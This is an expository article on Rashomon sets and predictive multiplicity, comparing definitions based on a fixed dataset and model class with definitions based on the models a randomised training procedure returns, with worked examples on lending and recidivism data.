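# Rashomon sets defined by randomised training procedures

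## What a Rashomon set is and where randomness enters training

A Rashomon set is a collection of predictive models that perform about equally well on the same task. Its members can still disagree about individual cases. For example, two credit models may each classify about 80% of applicants correctly, but one may approve a person whom the other turns down. Researchers usually define the set by a fixed dataset and a class of allowed models. Another definition is based on how developers obtain models in practice. Most modern training procedures make random choices, so repeating one on the same data produces a somewhat different model each time. Under this definition, the set consists of the models that the procedure is liable to return.

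### How a model comes out of data

Suppose a lender wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It has records of past borrowers, each containing facts such as income and existing debts and a label of either default or repayment. A model is a formula that predicts the label from the facts. This kind of task is usually called classification, in which the model assigns each case to one of a few preset categories. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) also illustrates classification with lending. Much of the research on Rashomon sets concerns binary classification, where there are only two categories.

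The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights in a neural network. Training means choosing their values. The hypothesis class is the set of all models that a given design could represent, including models that training would never find. Examples are all decision trees of a certain depth and all settings of the weights in a network of a certain shape.

Loss measures how badly a model does. The simplest version is the share of cases the model gets wrong, so a model with 80% accuracy has a loss of 0.20. A model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in its training records and then do worse on new applicants. Developers therefore commonly set aside some records before training, called held-out data or a test set, and compute the loss on those.

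The training procedure T is the whole recipe that turns a dataset D into a model. A run is one execution of T and yields one model.

### The random steps

Training a neural network begins with some initial values for the weights. The procedure takes a small batch of records, computes the loss on them, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. It then moves to the next batch, usually passing through the whole dataset many times. One full pass is an epoch. Chance can enter at several points, most of which Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, describe:

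- Initial weights: the procedure draws the starting values at random, typically from a bell curve centred on zero.
- Order of the data: the procedure shuffles the records, often before every epoch, so that different runs group them into different batches.
- Data augmentation: in work with images, many procedures also alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping a picture from left to right.
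- Dropout: at each step the procedure switches off a random selection of the network's units, as a guard against fitting the training records too closely.
- Noise added for privacy: some procedures add random noise to the weights, or to the calculations that update them, to hide whether any one person's record was in the data.
- Hardware non-determinism: processors that do many additions at once may do them in a varying order, which changes the rounding.

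Few training recipes include all of these sources of randomness. In the language-model runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for example, only the initial weights and the order of the data vary. Noise added for privacy can make an otherwise deterministic procedure random. Its formal basis is differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any given outcome of training. One way to meet this guarantee is to train an ordinary model and then add noise to the finished parameters. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this kind of training produces conflicting models even where the version without noise has a single best answer.

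A developer can use a seed to control all of these steps except the hardware. A seed is the starting number from which a computer calculates a sequence of "random" numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence, and so the same initial weights, shuffles and dropout, provided that everything else in the environment stays the same (*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, 2022). A developer can also give each step its own seed and vary one while keeping the others fixed.

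Randomness from the hardware is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for training, split long sums among thousands of parallel lanes and do not always combine the partial results in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, gives this as the typical cause of non-determinism in training.

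*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that fixing every random choice in training on a CPU reduced the share of predictions that changed between runs to zero. On a GPU, with the same choices fixed, the weights of different runs diverged within 100 training steps. The initial differences are tiny, but training amplifies them. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, the finished models varied nearly as much as when all the other sources of randomness were active. Developers can't control the hardware variation with a seed and can only switch it off, which slowed operations by about 15% in the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested.

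Even with the same seed, a training run may come out differently on another machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. For their own language model, they fixed the order of every sum and computed each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. Anyone can now check how the model was trained by replaying a step of the run on different hardware and getting the same result to the last bit. The recipe would still have produced a different model if the developers had picked another seed.

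The same training procedure therefore produces a range of scores across runs. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran each of 186 experiments 100 times, changing only the seed. The scores often did not follow a bell curve, especially in forecasting, where extreme underperformers were nearly three times as common as in image classification. The trained model also varies between runs. Kulynych and colleagues treat T(D), the result of training on a fixed dataset D, as a random variable. They call its probability distribution over possible models the model distribution.

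### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people tell a court very different stories about the same death and alleged rape. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) borrowed it to describe a common situation in data analysis, where a class of functions contains many different equations with about the same minimum error rate.

Breiman's easiest example is a regression, an equation that predicts a number from a weighted sum of variables. Given 30 variables, an analyst who wants to use only five has about 140,000 subsets to choose from, and many of them generally give an error within 1% of the lowest. The three such equations Breiman wrote out as an illustration share almost no variables, so an analyst would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter.

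The effect also appeared in decision trees, which predict by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. After removing a random 2–3% of the training data, Breiman could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

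Breiman criticised the habit of reading a fitted model as a description of how nature produced the data. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that because many models were equally good, analysts could not tell which one had generated the data. Later researchers had a more practical worry, that the choice among such models determines what happens to particular people.

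### The standard definition

To work with the effect mathematically, researchers collect the good models into a set:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F is the hypothesis class, L(f) is the loss of a model f, and L* is the lowest loss that any model in F achieves. The tolerance ε is how far a model's loss can exceed L* while the model still counts as good. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 21%. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, records other names that some authors use for the set, including "set of good models" and "ε-level set".

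The set includes a tolerance because measured loss is only a guide to future performance. A model with slightly higher loss on the available data may perform better in use, and Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) argue in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that ruling it out over so small a difference would be indefensible.

Researchers disagree about which data to compute L on. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) uses the training data. So do Marx and colleagues, because they expect their simple linear models to perform similarly on new cases. That assumption is riskier for large neural networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out data.

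A second difficulty is that neural network weights can vary continuously, so listing every good setting is generally infeasible. Apicella and colleagues therefore train 100 models in each experimental condition and keep those within ε of the best one. The result is an empirical Rashomon set. It contains only models that the training procedure reached, and its cutoff depends on the best model found in those runs.

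### Counting conflicting predictions

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models of similar performance make conflicting predictions for the same case. Marx and colleagues proposed two ways to measure it, both relative to a baseline, the model that a developer would normally deploy. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model's prediction differs from the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

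Consider three binary classifiers and ten cases. Each classifier makes two errors, so all three are 80% accurate.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Model C | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong | yes |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | yes |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | yes |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | yes |
| 5–10 | right | right | right | no |

Ambiguity is 4/10 because the models disagree on cases 1 to 4. Switching from A to B changes the predictions for cases 1 and 3, and switching from A to C changes those for cases 2 and 4, so discrepancy is 2/10 with A as the baseline. It is 4/10 with B as the baseline, because B and C differ on all four cases.

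Ambiguity does not depend on the baseline in this way. If two models in the set give different predictions for a case, at least one of them must also differ from the baseline. Apicella and colleagues therefore define ambiguity without the baseline, as the share of cases for which at least two models in the set give different predictions.

Accuracy limits discrepancy. In binary classification, two models conflict only where exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of conflicts cannot exceed their total errors. Marx and colleagues therefore bound discrepancy at twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. In the example, the bound is 0.40, and B and C reach it because their errors do not overlap.

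Ambiguity can be higher than discrepancy because each additional model may conflict on different points. Marx and colleagues construct a dataset of 100 points and four linear classifiers, each wrong on a different quarter of the points. Any two classifiers conflict on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because every point is misclassified by exactly one of the four.

Similarly accurate models can also disagree often on real data. Marx and colleagues examined records connected with COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Among models up to 1% less accurate than the best, one contradicted the baseline for over 17% of people, and at least one competing model gave a different prediction for 44%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports a milder result for about 17,500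 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where similarly accurate models agreed with one another much more than the theoretical worst case would suggest.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of models. Marx and colleagues searched a whole class of linear classifiers for the ones that conflict most with the baseline. Singh and Castillo compared a finite collection under extra restrictions, such as a rule that progress in rehabilitation must lower a prisoner's score. Also, an ambiguity of 44% means that, for 44% of people, at least one admissible model reverses the prediction, however unlikely a developer would be to arrive at that model.

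### Which models count

Any figure for ambiguity or discrepancy therefore depends on which models one decides to include in the set. Breiman's examples suggest different ways to decide. The regression equations compete because they fit one dataset about equally well, regardless of how an analyst might find them. The 32 neural-network solutions came from one procedure applied to one dataset, whereas the trees changed because of changes in the data.

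The later literature has the same split over whether "the models we might have had" means all those that fit this dataset, all those that this procedure could return on it, or all those that it could return on other datasets too. Ganesh and colleagues object that many formal definitions fix the hypothesis class or the dataset in advance, and so leave out choices that developers make while collecting data and training. Kulynych and colleagues keep the dataset fixed and count only the randomness in training. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) examines the effects of the dataset and the model's parameters together. One measure that Singh and Castillo adapt, self-consistency, is the probability that two models agree on a case after training on different samples of the same size.

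## The view that the dataset and model class fix the set

Under the standard definition, a model belongs to the Rashomon set if its loss is low enough, however it was found. The dataset, hypothesis class, loss and tolerance therefore determine the set before any training begins. A lender might get the same credit model from one training run, from the best of a thousand runs, or from a vendor. The model would approve and reject the same applicants in each case, so there is no obvious reason to include it in one case and exclude it in another.

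Defining the set this way is useful when a regulator asks the lender whether an equally accurate model would treat two groups of applicants more evenly. The lender could retrain its model 50 times without finding one, and one might still exist somewhere in the class. Only a search of the whole class can rule out such a model. Semenova and colleagues also argue that when many models are about equally good, it is reasonable to expect that some of them are easy to interpret or obey a fairness rule.

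The definition also covers models that someone picks on purpose. In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and du Pin Calmon (2022) warn that a malicious designer could select a model to change one person's score without detectably changing overall performance. The victim is harmed just as much even though ordinary training would hardly ever return that model.

### The set around a baseline model

Marx and colleagues define the set around a baseline classifier h0, the one with the fewest errors on the training data. A classifier h belongs to their set when its error rate R(h) (as distinct from R(ε), the set itself) is at most R(h0) + ε. This is the standard set with the error rate as the loss, as long as h0 is the best model in the class. A worse baseline would raise the cutoff and let more models in, so they find h0 with an integer-programming solver, which searches exhaustively and can prove that no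 linear classifier makes fewer errors. Any remaining conflict therefore cannot come from a badly trained baseline, and a developer can avoid it only by changing the data, the class or the constraints on the model.

They compute ambiguity one person at a time. For each person, the solver looks for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction. If its error rate is within ε of the baseline's, that person counts as ambiguous. One classifier found this way for the COMPAS data had the same training and test error as the baseline and agreed with it on every test case, but reversed the prediction for the person in question.

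Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 linear classifiers by a conventional method, varying only the penalties on large weights. Among those within 1% of the best, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%, compared with 44% and 17% in the full search. They conclude that a pool of fitted models can reveal conflicting predictions but cannot rule them out.

Across eight US criminal-justice datasets, the full search gave an ambiguity of 4% to 53% at the same tolerance. Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In the data on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans received them, compared with 37.2% of white people.

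*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* deals only with labels. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) applies the same approach to models that output a risk estimate, such as a 30% chance of default. There, a case counts as ambiguous if some competing model's estimate differs from the baseline's by at least δ, a threshold the analyst chooses.

### How far a good model can conflict with the baseline

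The bound on discrepancy follows from the fact that two binary classifiers conflict only where exactly one of them errs. Let b be the share of cases on which both h0 and h err. Then h0 errs alone on R(h0) − b of the cases, and h errs alone on R(h) − b. Adding the two gives:

conflict rate = R(h0) + R(h) − 2b ≤ R(h0) + R(h)

Every h in the set has an error rate of at most R(h0) + ε, which gives the bound of 2R(h0) + ε.

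Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give an example with two classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate. The two disagree on 1% of cases if the second fixes some of the first's errors and makes no new ones, and on 19% if their errors do not overlap.

Real models can be far from the worst case. The baseline for COMPAS had a training error of 32.7%, so with a tolerance of 1% the bound is 66.4%. The most conflicting model that Marx and colleagues found had an error rate of 33.6% and differed from the baseline on only 16.8% of people. Putting these figures into the equation gives a b of about 25%, which means the two models made most of their mistakes on the same people.

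The derivation uses nothing but error rates, so it holds for any two binary classifiers, including two runs of one training procedure.

### The share of the class that is good

Semenova and colleagues measure the size of the set by the Rashomon ratio, which is the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the hypothesis class. In a finite class whose models all have equal weight, this is the fraction of models within the tolerance. If 1,000 out of 100,000 models are within it, the ratio is 1%.

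Semenova and colleagues use the ratio to argue that a good simpler model probably exists. Their argument treats the simpler class as a random sample from the full one. With a ratio of 1%, a sample of 526 models out of 100,000 has at least a 99% chance of including a good one. With a ratio of 0.1%, it takes 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody would really choose a simpler class at random, but argue that some simple classes may be spread fairly evenly through complex ones, which would make a random sample a reasonable approximation.

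For an infinite class, such as all the settings of a network's weights, defining the ratio requires a rule for how much each region counts. Semenova and colleagues allow for a prior, ρ, a probability distribution over the models in the class. The ratio is then the probability that a model drawn from ρ belongs to the Rashomon set.

The Rashomon ratio can depend heavily on ρ. Suppose a classifier approves everyone with an income above some threshold, and thresholds between $20,000 and $30,000 are good. The ratio is 10% if ρ spreads its weight evenly from zero to $100,000, but 5% if the range extends to $200,000, even though the data and the good thresholds are the same. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, describe the choice of ρ as largely arbitrary.

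For a neural network, they suggest matching ρ to the distribution from which training draws the initial weights. They did this for a two-layer network and a small dataset of flower measurements, and could guarantee only that the ratio was at least about one in ten billion. This choice of ρ is less arbitrary, but it describes networks before training, so it does not give the probability that training will end at one good network rather than another.

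### Rashomon Capacity and the spread of scores

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and then pick the class with the highest score. Two models that give an applicant repayment scores of 0.49 and 0.51 will assign different labels, even though their scores are nearly equal. Hsu and du Pin Calmon therefore proposed Rashomon Capacity, which measures how widely the scores for a single case vary across the set.

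Let c be the number of classes. For a case x, each model h gives a list h(x) of c scores that add up to 1. The capacity is:

m(x) = 2^C, where C = max over w of min over q of the w-weighted average of KL(h(x) ‖ q)

Here w is a set of weights on the models in the Rashomon set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. For any given weights, q is the list of scores that is closest on average to the models' scores. The formula uses the weights that make this average distance largest. The result is 1 if all the models give identical scores, and c if, for every class, some model gives that class a score of 1.

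Hsu and du Pin Calmon compare two small sets of models for a two-class problem. The first set has three models, which give the first class scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and its capacity is about 1.01. The second has two models, which give that class scores of 0.85 and 0.10, and its capacity is about 1.37. The smaller set has the larger capacity because its scores are further apart.

In the set of three, removing the middle model would not change the spread of scores, because its score is a mixture of the other two. Hsu and du Pin Calmon prove more generally that, for any one case, at most c models are needed to capture the whole spread, even if the Rashomon set is infinite. Each model's c scores add up to 1, so only c − 1 of them can vary freely. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in a space of c − 1 dimensions is also a weighted average of at most c of those points.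 With two classes, the models with the lowest and highest scores are therefore enough.

An analyst who wants the capacity for one applicant can thus look for c extreme models without listing the whole set, although another applicant may need different models. For each class, Hsu and du Pin Calmon start with a trained neural network and adjust its weights to raise the applicant's score for that class, stopping when the loss exceeds the limit. In their experiments, this search found more spread than training 100 networks from different random initial weights did.

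The weights w in the formula do not depend on how often training produces each model. A model that training returns once in a million runs can count as much as one it returns half the time.

### Listing every good decision tree

For small decision trees, a program can now list the set exactly. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents SORTD, which lists trees from best to worst, as measured by error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf (an end point where the tree gives its prediction).

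SORTD relies on a tree's objective value being the sum of the values of its left and right branches. It keeps a ranked list of options for each branch and combines them only as needed. In one of the paper's examples, the best left and right branches each have a value of 0.10, so the best tree has a value of 0.20. Replacing the right branch with its second-best option gives a tree with a value of 0.42, and replacing the left branch instead gives one with a value of 0.50. The program outputs the 0.42 tree next and keeps the other in a queue. A user can stop it at any time and still have the best trees found so far, in order.

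Arslan and colleagues tested SORTD on 30 datasets, with trees up to five splits deep and sets of up to a million trees. SORTD computed most of the sets in under 10 seconds. The previous leading program, TreeFARMS, took up to 100 times as long.

Repeated training was a poor substitute for this kind of search. In a test on regression trees, Arslan and colleagues ran two conventional programs for a minute, building trees from repeated random samples of the data. Both found orders of magnitude fewer trees within 10% of the best than SORTD did.

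A full listing can also be used to answer the regulator's question about fairness, at least for shallow trees. Arslan and colleagues took the ten million best trees for one problem and checked each for equality of opportunity, which compares how often a model correctly identifies positive cases in two groups. They could then identify the fairest tree at each level of accuracy. A fairness criterion may not narrow the choice to one model, though. When Marx and colleagues used one to break ties among their linear classifiers for COMPAS, 102 models were still within 1% of the best on that criterion.

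The method requires every feature to be a yes-or-no question. Finding even one optimal tree is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. With only ten features and a depth of four, the set may contain more than a trillion trees.

### When a few data points change

If the dataset fixes the Rashomon set, changing a few records could change the set. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a limit on how much. If two datasets of n cases differ in at most K of them, every model in the Rashomon set for one dataset at tolerance ε is also in the set for the other at tolerance ε + 2K/n.

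Changing K cases can raise a model's error rate by at most K/n and lower the best model's error rate by at most K/n, so the gap between them grows by at most 2K/n.

Hsu and colleagues checked this on four datasets, using complete sets of decision trees with a tolerance of 0.03. They removed up to 6% of the cases from one cluster of similar records and replaced them with duplicates from another cluster, flipping each duplicate's label with 50% probability. With the wider tolerance, every original tree stayed in the set, as the theorem requires. With the original tolerance, some trees dropped out, and more dropped out as the changes grew.

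The paper also reports that more than 80% of the trees remained after a 6% change. Its main text gives this figure for the wider tolerance, but the theorem and the paper's appendix both imply 100% at that tolerance. The figure is probably for the original tolerance, which would make it the more informative of the two results.

The guarantee weakens quickly as more of the dataset changes. For a 6% change, the tolerance must rise from 0.03 to 0.15, which could also admit a great many worse trees. A bootstrap sample, which imitates a fresh dataset by drawing cases with replacement, typically leaves out over a third of the original cases, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a change that large.

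### Problems with large, flexible classes

This kind of exact search is not possible for neural networks. Hsu and du Pin Calmon note that researchers can obtain only a small number of the good networks, so any estimate of multiplicity is likely to be too low. The Rashomon ratio does not help either, because almost all their estimates of it were zero for networks with millions of parameters.

It is also unclear how many models in the set would ever result from training. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models, which showed less than a quarter of the ambiguity that the full search found. A larger or more varied pool might have narrowed that gap, but no ordinary fitting method may return some of the conflicting models.

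Whether this matters depends on what is wrong with a conflicting prediction. An applicant might object that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, so the lender's evidence does not justify the refusal. That objection holds as long as such a model exists. The applicant might instead object that the refusal was a matter of luck. That objection depends on how likely the lender was to get a model that approves the loan, and the standard set does not include such probabilities.

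Flexible model classes can also make ambiguity meaningless. Hsu and du Pin Calmon imagine a dataset of 1,000 cases, a perfect baseline and a tolerance of 0.001, so that a model may get one case wrong. If the class is large enough, then for each case it contains a model that errs only on that case. Ambiguity is then 100%, even though each model differs from the baseline on one case and any two differ from each other on only two.

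New applicants' records are not in the data, so they do not affect the loss at all. A sufficiently flexible class will contain a model that matches the baseline on every recorded case but gives a new applicant the opposite answer. Such a model exists whether the applicant is clear-cut or borderline, so its existence does not help to tell the two apart.

### Restricting the class

A defender of the standard definition can reply that the problem comes from the model class. A linear classifier or a shallow tree usually cannot change its prediction for one person without changing it for similar people, so in such a class ambiguity does separate some people from others. Marx and colleagues found ambiguity as low as 4%, so in at least one of their datasets nearly everyone would have received the same prediction from every good linear model. Hsu and du Pin Calmon also observe that penalties on the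 weights can reduce Rashomon Capacity in logistic regression, which is a linear classifier.

A developer who restricts the model class may still have plenty of good models to choose from. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) computed Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, for trees and linear models of varying complexity, and found that the ratio tends to be larger in simpler classes. Many of the models counted in the ratio may make the same predictions, so a larger ratio does not mean that simpler classes produce more conflict.

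The reply works best where a simple class is accurate enough, as it may be for many tables of records about people. It is less useful for images or text, where developers generally rely on large networks. The developer also has to choose the restriction, and a different choice can give the same person a different status. For a large network, the natural restriction would be to exclude models that training never reaches, but identifying those requires a description of the training procedure. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define the set in both ways, around a baseline model and from models sampled from a randomised training procedure.

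## The view that the training procedure defines the set

A lender that uses a neural network usually runs a training procedure and deploys the model it returns, rather than searching the whole hypothesis class. Some researchers therefore include in the Rashomon set only the models that the procedure could have returned on the same data, and give more weight to those it returns more often.

### The model distribution

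Kulynych and colleagues treat T(D) as a random variable. They hold fixed the dataset and the case x that needs a prediction, so only the random steps inside T can change the outcome. Each training run with a new seed is an independent draw from the model distribution.

When a developer adds Gaussian noise to the trained weights of a logistic regression for privacy, the model distribution is a Gaussian centred on the model before noise was added. If that original model is the only one with the lowest loss, it is the only member of the standard Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero, but running the training procedure T on the data D can still produce many different models. Nobody can write down the model distribution of a large neural network in this way, but a developer can sample from it by retraining.

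Researchers who define the set by the training procedure still have to decide which random steps to vary. Kulynych and colleagues vary only the noise added for privacy and hold the initial weights fixed, while other researchers vary everything that the seed controls.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave an earlier version of the idea in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar performance on held-out data. They studied pipelines that developers use, because these include tricks that are hard to fit into a theory, such as stopping training early. For each pipeline, they trained several copies of a model, usually differing only in their initial weights, and checked that the copies scored about the same on the test set. They then gave the copies harder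 tests, such as pixelated photographs or medical images from a different type of camera. Scores on these tests varied much more between copies, sometimes an order of magnitude more.

In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) calls each group of copies a Rashomon set and acknowledges noticing only afterwards that Breiman had already done a small version of the experiment.

### How often two runs conflict

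Take one loan applicant, and let p be the share of runs that predict the positive class, here repayment. Two independent runs conflict if the first predicts repayment and the second predicts default, which has a probability of p(1 − p). They also conflict if the predictions are the other way round, which is equally likely. The total probability of a conflict is 2p(1 − p). Kulynych and colleagues define disagreement as twice that:

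μ(x) = 2 × Pr(two independent runs give x different labels) = 4p(1 − p)

Two runs conflict at most half the time, when p is 0.5, so doubling the probability of conflict gives a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that a run is equally likely to predict either class.

Two runs give conflicting predictions 18% of the time when 90% of runs predict repayment (μ = 0.36), and 49% of the time when 58% do (μ = 0.97).

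The 58% figure comes from a real record in a mammography dataset, for a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. Kulynych and colleagues trained 5,000 models at each of several privacy levels. With strong privacy (ε = 0.5), about 58% of the models classified the tumour as malignant and 42% as benign. With weaker privacy (ε = 2.5), disagreement for the same patient was about 0.55, which corresponds to a p of about 0.84 by the formula.

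Disagreement stays high over a wide range of p. It is still 0.96 when 60% of runs give the same label, so a value near 1 does not necessarily mean an even split. It is also 0.36 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so it does not show which label most runs give. An applicant would probably want to know p as well.

The formula works only for two classes. For a task with ten kinds of image, Kulynych and colleagues treat each model as ten yes-or-no classifiers and average the results.

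### Which runs belong to the set

Researchers disagree about whether a run has to perform well to be included in the set. Kulynych and colleagues include every run, because discarding the inaccurate ones would break the privacy guarantee. They note that their method also works with an accuracy filter.

In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) draw m models from T(D), the randomised training procedure applied to the dataset, and require each to have an average loss of at most ε on that dataset. They call the result the empirical Rashomon set. Their ε is a cap on the loss itself. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases, a cap of 0.01 would admit no models, and a cap of 0.21 would match a tolerance of 0.01 above the best model's loss.

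Watson-Daniels and colleagues restate this definition and allow any measure of performance in place of the loss. They present it as a Rashomon set without a baseline, because the developer compares each run with a fixed number, not another model.

Both versions require all m models to pass, so a developer has to keep training until m models do. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which the developer trains each model from scratch with new random initial weights and rejects any that misses the requirement.

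Ganesh and colleagues define a distribution over the models in the Rashomon set. They start with each model's probability given the data, set it to zero for models outside the set, and divide the remaining probabilities by their total. If the set contains three models with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing by their total of 0.8 gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

Their formula does not require the original probabilities to come from training. If the probabilities do come from training, and the requirement is a fixed cap, the new distribution is exactly the one a developer samples from by retraining and rejecting models that exceed the cap. Ganesh and colleagues also measure predictive multiplicity as the variance of the predictions under this distribution. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is a quarter of the disagreement among the good models.

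Apicella and colleagues measure ε from the best run in the pool, so their cutoff depends on which runs the developer happened to get.

These rules can give quite different results. Suppose a lender makes ten runs, which decide on one applicant as follows:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 21.4 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
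| Approve? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

If these ten runs stand for the whole model distribution, the applicant's figures are:

| Rule | Runs that count | p | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 1–10 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Error of at most 21.5% | 1–8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Error within 1 percentage point of the best run | 1–6 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Suppose an eleventh run has an error of 19.4% and approves the applicant. Under the fixed cap, the set gains one model and loses none. Under the rule based on the best run, the cutoff moves to 20.4%, which leaves only runs 1 to 3 and the new one. All four approve the applicant, so μ falls to zero.

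The terminology is not settled either. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses "empirical Rashomon set" for all the models in a class with test error within ε of a chosen reference model's. This is a version of the standard set, so membership does not depend on the training procedure.

### What changes from the standard set

Each model now has a probability of being returned by training. In the earlier example of classifiers A, B and C, cases 1 to 4 all counted equally towards ambiguity. Suppose training returns A in 90% of runs, B in 9% and C in 1%. On cases 1 and 3 only B differs from the others, so μ is 0.33. On cases 2 and 4 only C differs, and μ is 0.04.

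Rashomon Capacity also puts weights on models, but chooses the weights that spread the scores most. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) adapts it to a practitioner who picks one model from the set for reasons nobody else knows. It treats the choice as an unknown distribution and computes the worst case. A lender that deploys whatever model a single run returns can use the model distribution as the weights, so it doesn't need to assume the worst case.

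The set excludes models that training never returns, even if their loss is low. This may remove many of the conflicting models that an exhaustive search finds. However, if training adds Gaussian noise to the weights, it could in principle return any model in the class. The models it almost never returns hardly affect μ, but they would greatly affect ambiguity if someone computed it over every model that training could produce.

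A limit on the loss would not by itself exclude them. Long and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis class is unrestricted, m models that each have a loss of at most ε can have an ambiguity of mε, up to 100%. This extends the earlier example of four classifiers, each wrong on a different quarter of the points, and it holds even if every model is equally accurate for every group of people. The proof shows that such a collection exists, but not that any ordinary training procedure would produce it.

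If the prior ρ is the model distribution, the Rashomon ratio becomes the probability that a run passes. It then measures how reliably the procedure finds good models rather than how common they are in the class. A developer can estimate it by counting the runs that pass. In the example with ten runs, it is 0.8 under the fixed cap.

This figure can be high even for large networks, where the ratio for the whole class is practically zero. On a dataset of clothing images, Apicella and colleagues found that nearly all of their 100 runs passed even at small tolerances.

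On tabular data, the share depended on which random steps varied. Varying the initial weights generally gave the smallest sets, and varying the order of the data usually gave the largest. Fewer runs come close to the best one when accuracy is more spread out. On a dataset of spoken letters, the standard deviation of test accuracy was typically about 1.7 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, and about 1 point when only the order of the data did.

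The share can also depend on the number of runs. Apicella and colleagues drew smaller samples from their pools and compared the share that passed in each sample with the share in the full pool. The two typically differed by about 14 percentage points for samples of 10 models and about 3 for samples of 50. This may be partly because a larger pool tends to contain a better best run, which makes the cutoff stricter.

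### Swapping one run for another

Churn is the share of cases whose prediction changes when one model replaces another, for example when a lender retrains on new records. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that deploying a different training run from the start does not reduce future churn on average if the lender has no information to guide the choice.

Let h and h′ be two independent runs of T on the same data, and let g be any fixed model that will replace whichever one the lender deploys. Writing C for churn, the lemma is:

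E[ C(h, g) − C(h′, g) ] = 0

The expected difference equals the expected churn of h minus the expected churn of h′. The two runs come from the same distribution and are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the expected difference is zero. The published proof also rewrites churn as a difference in error rates. This step is wrong, because two equally accurate models can make different predictions, but the result does not need it.

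Suppose half of all runs would have a churn of 4% and the other half 10%. Any single run has an expected churn of 7%, but in a particular pair, one run may be 6 percentage points better than the other. A lender that could measure both and keep the better one would get 10% churn only if both runs had it, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected churn would be 5.5%. With five runs to choose from, it would be about 4.2%.

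Watson-Daniels and colleagues say the lemma shows that replacing the current model with another from the set will not reduce churn. This is true only if the lender knows nothing about the individual runs. They later suggest training a set without a baseline and choosing the model that might minimise expected churn, which is consistent with the lemma. But the lender must choose before the update exists, so it has to estimate churn from simulated updates.

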